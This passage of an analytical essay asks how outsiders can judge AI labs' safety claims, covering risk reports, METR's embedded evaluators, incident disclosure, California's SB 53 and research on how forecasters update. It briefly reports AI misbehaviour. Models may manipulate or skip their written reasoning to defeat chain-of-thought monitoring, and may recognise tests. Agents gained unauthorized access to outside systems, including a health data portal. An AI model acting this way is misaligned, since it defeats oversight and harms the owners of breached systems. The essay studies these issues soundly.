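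Outsiders can test claims about capabilities better than the rest of the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anyone who buys access to a model can look for evidence on that. The report also claims that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably stop most kinds of harm, but judging those claims requires training records and monitoring data that only Anthropic has. The relevant section of the *Risk Report* mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, whose capabilities the public can't test.

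An argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve, so the labs will have to rely more on the parts that outsiders can't see. The labs may not see those parts well themselves. One way they try to is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", since the newest models can manipulate that reasoning or do without it.

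Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on tests of alignment. Anthropic lists a similar worry among its report's limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Good behaviour under examination may be weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere, so a lab has much the same problem judging its models that outsiders have judging the lab, and even a completely honest lab could be wrong about the claims that matter most.

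The reviews contain some evidence about candour. Anthropic left examples out of the public version of its misalignment section, and after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR likewise found that the public section on automated research understated the acceleration. Both times, the public version was more reassuring. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since details of monitoring could help someone evade it. Two cases are also weak evidence, because if omissions were as likely to hide good news as bad, both would hide bad news a quarter of the time.

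### A report and an interview at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within about two months. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up from AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

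Greenblatt's rule favours the October account, which has numbers and a defined measure, while "major factor" is vague. But both accounts could be true. Progress tends to slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, so AI could be contributing a great deal while only keeping the index on its earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of gains that came after the October figures. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right, because Google decides what goes into the index, and nobody seems to have published an assessment of DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic.

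Anthropic shows a similar pattern. METR thought the speed-up figure in Anthropic's August report was too low, while Amodei overstated in interviews how much of the company's code AI was writing. Formal documents may therefore be biased too, towards calm rather than the excitement of interviews. Two labs are too few to establish this, but it is a reason to ask which result a lab would have preferred, even when its statements are precise.

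### What outsiders learn late

People can also test claims they otherwise could not check when something a lab had not announced comes out. Kahn reports that evidence surfaced in early September of an incident involving OpenAI's agents that the company had failed to disclose. The same month, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a public health data portal in June, according to Information Age. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

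Anyone who judged OpenAI in July by its published incidents was missing most of the spring's failures. If a lab takes four months to disclose each incident, someone counting incidents from the past six months will see about a third of them. Labs publish benchmark scores at launch, without this delay, so at any moment a lab's visible record looks better than its full one.

A lab may disclose an incident late because it didn't know about it, so a delay doesn't show that the lab was hiding something. On July 30 Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material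 to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is moderately good evidence that the search works. A search that caught half of such incidents would find all four only 6% of the time, but one that caught 80% would do so 41% of the time. Incidents already known may also be easier to find than the rest. The finding that there were no others is therefore weaker than the finding of these four, though both come from the same careful document.

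Insiders are another source that the lab doesn't control. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had found these models hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

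Sobel's opportunist can prepare for claims that people will check but has much less control over what colleagues tell a reporter, so leaks are valuable evidence. This leak is some evidence that the labs' alarm isn't marketing, since employees seem to be at least as worried in private as their leaders are in public. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low", which was about the models it had in July. But readers can't track the accuracy of anonymous employees over time, and the most worried ones may have been the most willing to talk.

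### Checking in place of trusting

If accuracy on public claims is such weak evidence about private ones, outsiders could try to check the private ones directly. In the example at the start, an opportunistic lab gets only half of its uncheckable claims right. If an auditor investigates a random sample of these claims, each one that holds up has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Five in a row raise the skeptic's confidence in the lab from 20% to 86%, whereas fifty correct benchmark scores left it at 20%. This works only if the auditor picks the claims, because a lab would pick true ones.

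Cotra writes that the labs' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgments for themselves. They could also tell which investigators did good work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

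#### Outside access

Outside access has grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic did hold a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who began work under older terms, but it neither used the veto nor redacted anything.

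Access lets METR check a great deal, but METR could publish less as it saw more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and readers got their whole review. For its November assessment, METR saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, but Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence before publication. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable aim, though readers can't confirm that each cut served it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

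The critic SE Gyges (2026) thinks the arrangement is worse than useless, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, so it lacks the legal powers of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

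Gyges wrote a month before the new terms, which removed the veto but not Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. METR's two critical reviews since then are some evidence that its social ties haven't silenced it. The staffing point is hard to answer. The six evaluators, each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, would need more than 450 years to read all 481 million. They will have to rely on automated searches and on staff who tell them where to look. Even so, the prospect of an outside reader can help, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

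More evaluators would help with the doubts about METR if they reached their views separately. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. METR, for its part, has experience with several labs. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would go rogue. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

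#### Proofs and published codes

A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust a lab about a theorem, though the lab still chooses which theorems to prove. Such a proof can't do the same for safety yet, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive the people it works for" as a mathematical statement.

Anthropic already publishes hashes of the software flaws it reports, and a lab could do the same with its internal log of incidents. If it published a hash of the log every week, an auditor or a court could later confirm that nobody had rewritten an entry, but not that staff had entered every incident.

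#### Reports required by law

California's SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. These are mechanisms that prevent falsehoods, in Greenblatt's sense, and they cover statements outsiders can't test. Anthropic has now filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator, and lying in it carries a similar penalty.

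The developer is still the first to judge whether an incident is critical. The law defines the term narrowly, so an agent that breaks into an outside system without injuring anyone may not count. The developer also writes the framework that the state then holds it to, which gives it a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, one that contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Many of the claims that outsiders most want to check concern those internal models, and the public still depends on the voluntary scaling policy and on what Anthropic lets METR publish about them.

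## What people do when predictions resolve

Outside evaluators and reporting laws should give people more outcomes by which to judge the labs. But the argument for convergence also depends on people learning from those outcomes roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do, but none of the studies below measured trust in an AI lab, so they apply to the labs only by analogy.

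### Learning who is good at something

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether people can learn how accurate a source is when they also know its politics. Americans recruited online guessed which coloured shapes were "blaps". The right answers were random, so nobody could get better. After each guess, participants saw the answer of one of four other people and then learned who had been right. Between guesses, they gave their opinions on political statements and saw what the same person thought.

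The four people were really computer programs. Two were right on 80% of the shapes and two on 50%. In each pair, one agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and the other on 20%. Participants saw 20 shape answers from each source, a short record but enough to learn from. If someone knows that a source is right either 80% or 50% of the time and sees it get 16 out of 20, the odds that it is an 80% source go up 47-fold.

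Participants then rated each source's competence at the shape task from 0 to 100. Next they did more of the task, choosing each time which of two sources to hear from, and they believed that a bonus depended on their performance. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first run was completed by 97 people and the second by 101.

| Source | Competence rating, first and second experiment | Share of choices, first and second experiment |
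|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's politics, right 80% of the time | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
| Shares the participant's politics, right 50% of the time | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
| Opposite politics, right 80% of the time | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| Opposite politics, right 50% of the time | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

People did learn from the record, since they rated the accurate sources four to seven points higher. But politics, which had nothing to do with shapes, moved the ratings by nine to 13 points. In both experiments, participants thought a like-minded source that was only guessing was better at shapes than an accurate source they disagreed with. They also chose to hear from the guesser more often in the first experiment, but in the second that difference was not statistically significant.

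The researchers dropped participants who hadn't noticed which sources shared their politics, more than a third of each sample, so these results cover only those who had. Something similar could happen with the labs if, say, people who like a company's position on regulation overrate its benchmark scores. But the experiment was about competence. A program that guesses at shapes has no reason to mislead anyone, so the results don't show how people learn whether a source is honest or keeps its promises.

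Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that separates the effects of outcomes and agreement on people's opinions of others. Participants judged financial assets and saw another person's judgments before learning how the assets had performed. They immediately raised their opinion of someone who agreed with them, and updated it again when they learned the outcome. They gave a lot of credit for correct judgments that matched their own, but hardly any for correct judgments that didn't.

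Judging people by whether they share one's view is understandable when the outcome is never revealed, as in the model of Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang. Once the outcome is known, it is harder to defend withholding credit from someone who disagreed and was right. If anything, a correct prediction should earn more credit when the participant got the question wrong. Suppose half of all questions are so easy that everybody gets them right. On the hard ones, a skilled person is right 80% of the time, and everyone else, including the participant, is right half the time. If the participant and the other person are both right, the question was probably easy, so the odds that the other person is skilled should rise only by a factor of 1.12. If the participant was wrong and the other person was right, the question must have been hard, and the odds should rise by a factor of 1.6.

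By this reasoning, outsiders who had doubted that AI was speeding up research should have given lab staff more credit after METR's November report than outsiders who had expected a speedup. The experiment suggests that many people would do the opposite.

People can also keep using a source after learning that it is unreliable. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, ran experiments with more than 7,000 American voters. In one, they described an official report estimating that a bill to raise the minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published two articles on the report, one giving both figures and one giving only the job losses. Half the participants were told about the first article and half about the second. A second experiment did the same with a Republican healthcare plan and an article that left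 out the figure favourable to Republicans. Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the newspaper's economic stories.

Biden and Trump voters both expected the newsletter to be less accurate when the newspaper had left out a figure, whichever side the omission helped. But the omission reduced sign-ups mainly when it helped the other side. Among Biden voters, 18.1% signed up after hearing about the balanced article on the minimum wage. The omission that favoured Republicans cut this by 8.6 points. Sign-ups were 2.6 points lower with the omission that favoured Democrats, a difference that could be chance. Among Trump voters, the omission that favoured Democrats cut sign-ups by 5.2 points from 19.1%, and the one that favoured Republicans made no detectable difference.

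Chopra and colleagues estimate that readers cared about as much about having their beliefs confirmed as about accuracy. If people treat lab reports the same way, a deferrer and a skeptic could both notice that a report leaves out bad news, but only the skeptic would stop reading. Signing up for a newsletter isn't the same as believing it, though, and participants reacted to one article, not to a growing record. In an earlier experiment led by Chopra, adding a fact-checking service didn't necessarily make people less likely to stick to their own side's news, which is also discouraging for outside checks.

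### Explaining away a miss

Experts often have a theory they want to defend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, expertise increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Better forecasters differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. The probabilities foxes gave were closer to how often events happened. Foxes were also more willing to change their minds when something unexpected happened, and more likely to remember their mistakes.

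Tetlock also tracked how experts reacted when their forecasts came true or failed, as *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes. He named two common excuses for failed forecasts. In the timing defence, the expert says the event is still coming and only the date was wrong. In the close-call defence, the expert says it almost happened. Vague wording makes both excuses easier. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, notes that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context.

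In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recounts his best-known example, the reaction to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. In the early 1980s American liberals worried that Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained but would never change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives, for instance, credited American pressure with forcing the change.

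Two camps can both become more confident after seeing the same results. Suppose one theory gives each of ten events an 80% chance, a rival theory gives each a 20% chance, and five of the ten happen. Each event that happens multiplies the odds for the first theory by four, and each that doesn't divides them by four, so the ten results together leave the odds unchanged. But someone who counts the five hits and excuses the five misses as bad timing will multiply the odds for the first theory by about 1,000. A supporter of the rival who counts the misses and dismisses the hits as flukes will divide those odds by about 1,000.

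Forecasters who say they were wrong only about timing are sometimes right. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic about eight months late, so rejecting his whole view of AI when the deadline passed would have been an overreaction. A forecaster who gives a probability for each date in advance loses some credit, but not all of it, when the event comes late. It is a mistake to take full credit for predictions that come true on time and lose none for those that don't.

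Tetlock and his co-authors recommend forecasting tournaments as a remedy because precise probabilities pressure the losers "to either acknowledge mistakes or trivialize them", though losers can still choose to trivialize them.

The experts Tetlock studied were defending their own forecasts. People who defer to the labs or doubt them are judging someone else's, so they should find it easier to admit a miss, unless they have publicly argued for one side. His findings therefore apply more directly to the labs' leaders and best-known critics than to ordinary readers.

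### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Tetlock also works with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has studied a disagreement much closer to the one about the labs. From June to October 2022, FRI ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants as experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. AI experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than superforecasters did. Neither group persuaded the other much, although FRI gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

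#### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people who disagreed specifically about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. All 11 people in the concerned group were domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The skeptics doubted that AI would be catastrophic, which is different from doubting the labs.

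The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

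The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that a typical pair of opponents expected the answer to shrink the gap between them from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

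If every crux closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 cruxes to halve the disagreement. It would probably take more, because the answers are likely to be correlated. Resolving a crux may also start new arguments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which falls short of the METR crux. One side could still treat it as nearly the same thing, and the other as an unrelated security failure.

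Some events could still change these people's estimates, even though the expected shift is small. To illustrate the most informative questions, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person who starts at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower this person's estimate to 6% if it happened and raise it to 30% if it didn't. For a skeptic at 1%, the equivalent event would raise the estimate to 3.4%. However, mostly different events would matter to each side. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, while the skeptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI visibly seeking power.

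Both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people would assume their peers had learned something. That is reasonable, but it could make everyone slower to change their minds if each person waits for the others.

Scientists who work with their opponents report more changes of mind. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had updated somewhat, 24% described no updating, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. These are self-reports about how open-minded the project was, so the true share who updated may be lower. The scientists also often had new experiments to look at, while FRI's participants were arguing about 2100.

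#### Scoring the short-run questions

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
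| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule from the discussion of lab forecasts, the experts beat the superforecasters by six bits over these four questions. If the questions were independent, an observer who had been undecided between the two groups should be about 98% sure that the experts are better at forecasting AI. But all four results depended on the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If the four count as one question with their average margin of 1.5 bits, the observer should be about 74% sure.

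Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. That gives some support to the 2023 skeptics, who tended to assume that the world changes slowly, though the same rule would have done terribly on the AI questions.

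The most important result for this dispute is that people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be, so the resolved questions did not show that either camp forecast better. A modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, because there were only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and the forecasters were similarly accurate. The scores also can't show whether the outcomes changed anyone's mind, because FRI was grading forecasts from 2022. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance may think differently about AI now.

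One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that if people with a strong forecasting record aren't moved by a long argument for AI risk, that is good evidence against the argument. This is a sensible rule in general, but the result also complicates it. On AI, the superforecasters in the tournament turned out to have a worse record than the experts. Those experts were not the same group as the concerned participants of 2023, so their success doesn't vindicate the 25% estimate either.

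FRI's participants were also judging AI and one another, and nobody asked them to rate a company. Someone can think AI has a 20% chance of ending civilization whether they believe all of the numbers Anthropic publishes or none of them.

### Changes of mind in 2026

Forecasters have changed their predictions more this year than FRI's participants did in 2023. The AI Futures Project tracks what it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published its model, and moved Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in the middle of the year. The sharp move to 2027 for AI that can replace the best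 human researchers came in November, after METR's report. Until then, even the author who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The group had published a number, and when METR's estimate came out well above it, they changed their forecast within days without claiming to have been nearly right. This is roughly what Tetlock would want from foxes. The group's forecast moved in the same direction three times in a year, which is only weak evidence that they were too slow each time. Someone who updates correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but even if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time.

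The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November under the headline "I was seriously wrong". The two groups define their milestones differently, so their dates aren't exactly comparable, but both have moved towards the labs' own dates.

The AI Futures Project's members were never skeptical about the speed of AI progress, so I would be wrong to read the shift in their views as skeptics coming to agree with the labs.

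Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now expects the same developments as its leaders, but sooner. He believes the labs about how fast AI is improving but still does not trust them with the AI they are building.

These forecasters responded to METR's report, again not to a lab's track record. To accept the report, a reader has to trust Anthropic enough to believe it didn't falsify its internal data, and has to believe that METR analysed the data competently. But METR thought Anthropic's public account was too low, so a reader could finish the report expecting powerful AI sooner and trusting Anthropic's public statements less.

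Other people have accepted the fast progress but still disagree about its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on the technology.

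FRI found a similar pattern in 2023, when its two groups largely agreed about AI's future capabilities but disagreed about the consequences. The median probability that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

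Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the labs' track records will make the dispute look more settled than it is, because most resolved claims are about verifiable tasks. A machine-checked proof counts as soon as Lean verifies it, while a forecast about how AI will change hospitals or law firms may take years to judge. Someone who expects rapid economic change can reply that verifiable work includes most software and a good deal of science, so success there matters a great deal by itself.

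There has been some convergence on how quickly AI is improving, at least among people who publish forecasts and are willing to revise them in public, but much less on what the improvement will lead to. These changes of mind provide almost no evidence about whether the labs are trustworthy, since nobody was forecasting that.

Researchers could ask deferrers and skeptics how likely a lab's next 20 independent claims are to hold up, and separately how honest they think the lab is, then ask both questions again after an agreed judge has ruled on all 20. In the Beta example, where the two sides start at 0.8 and 0.2, the gap between their reliability estimates should shrink from 0.6 to 0.2. If the gap hardly shrank, people would be discounting outcomes they had agreed to accept. If it shrank as predicted but their views of the lab's honesty didn't change, that would fit the case in which honest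 and dishonest labs can produce the same record.
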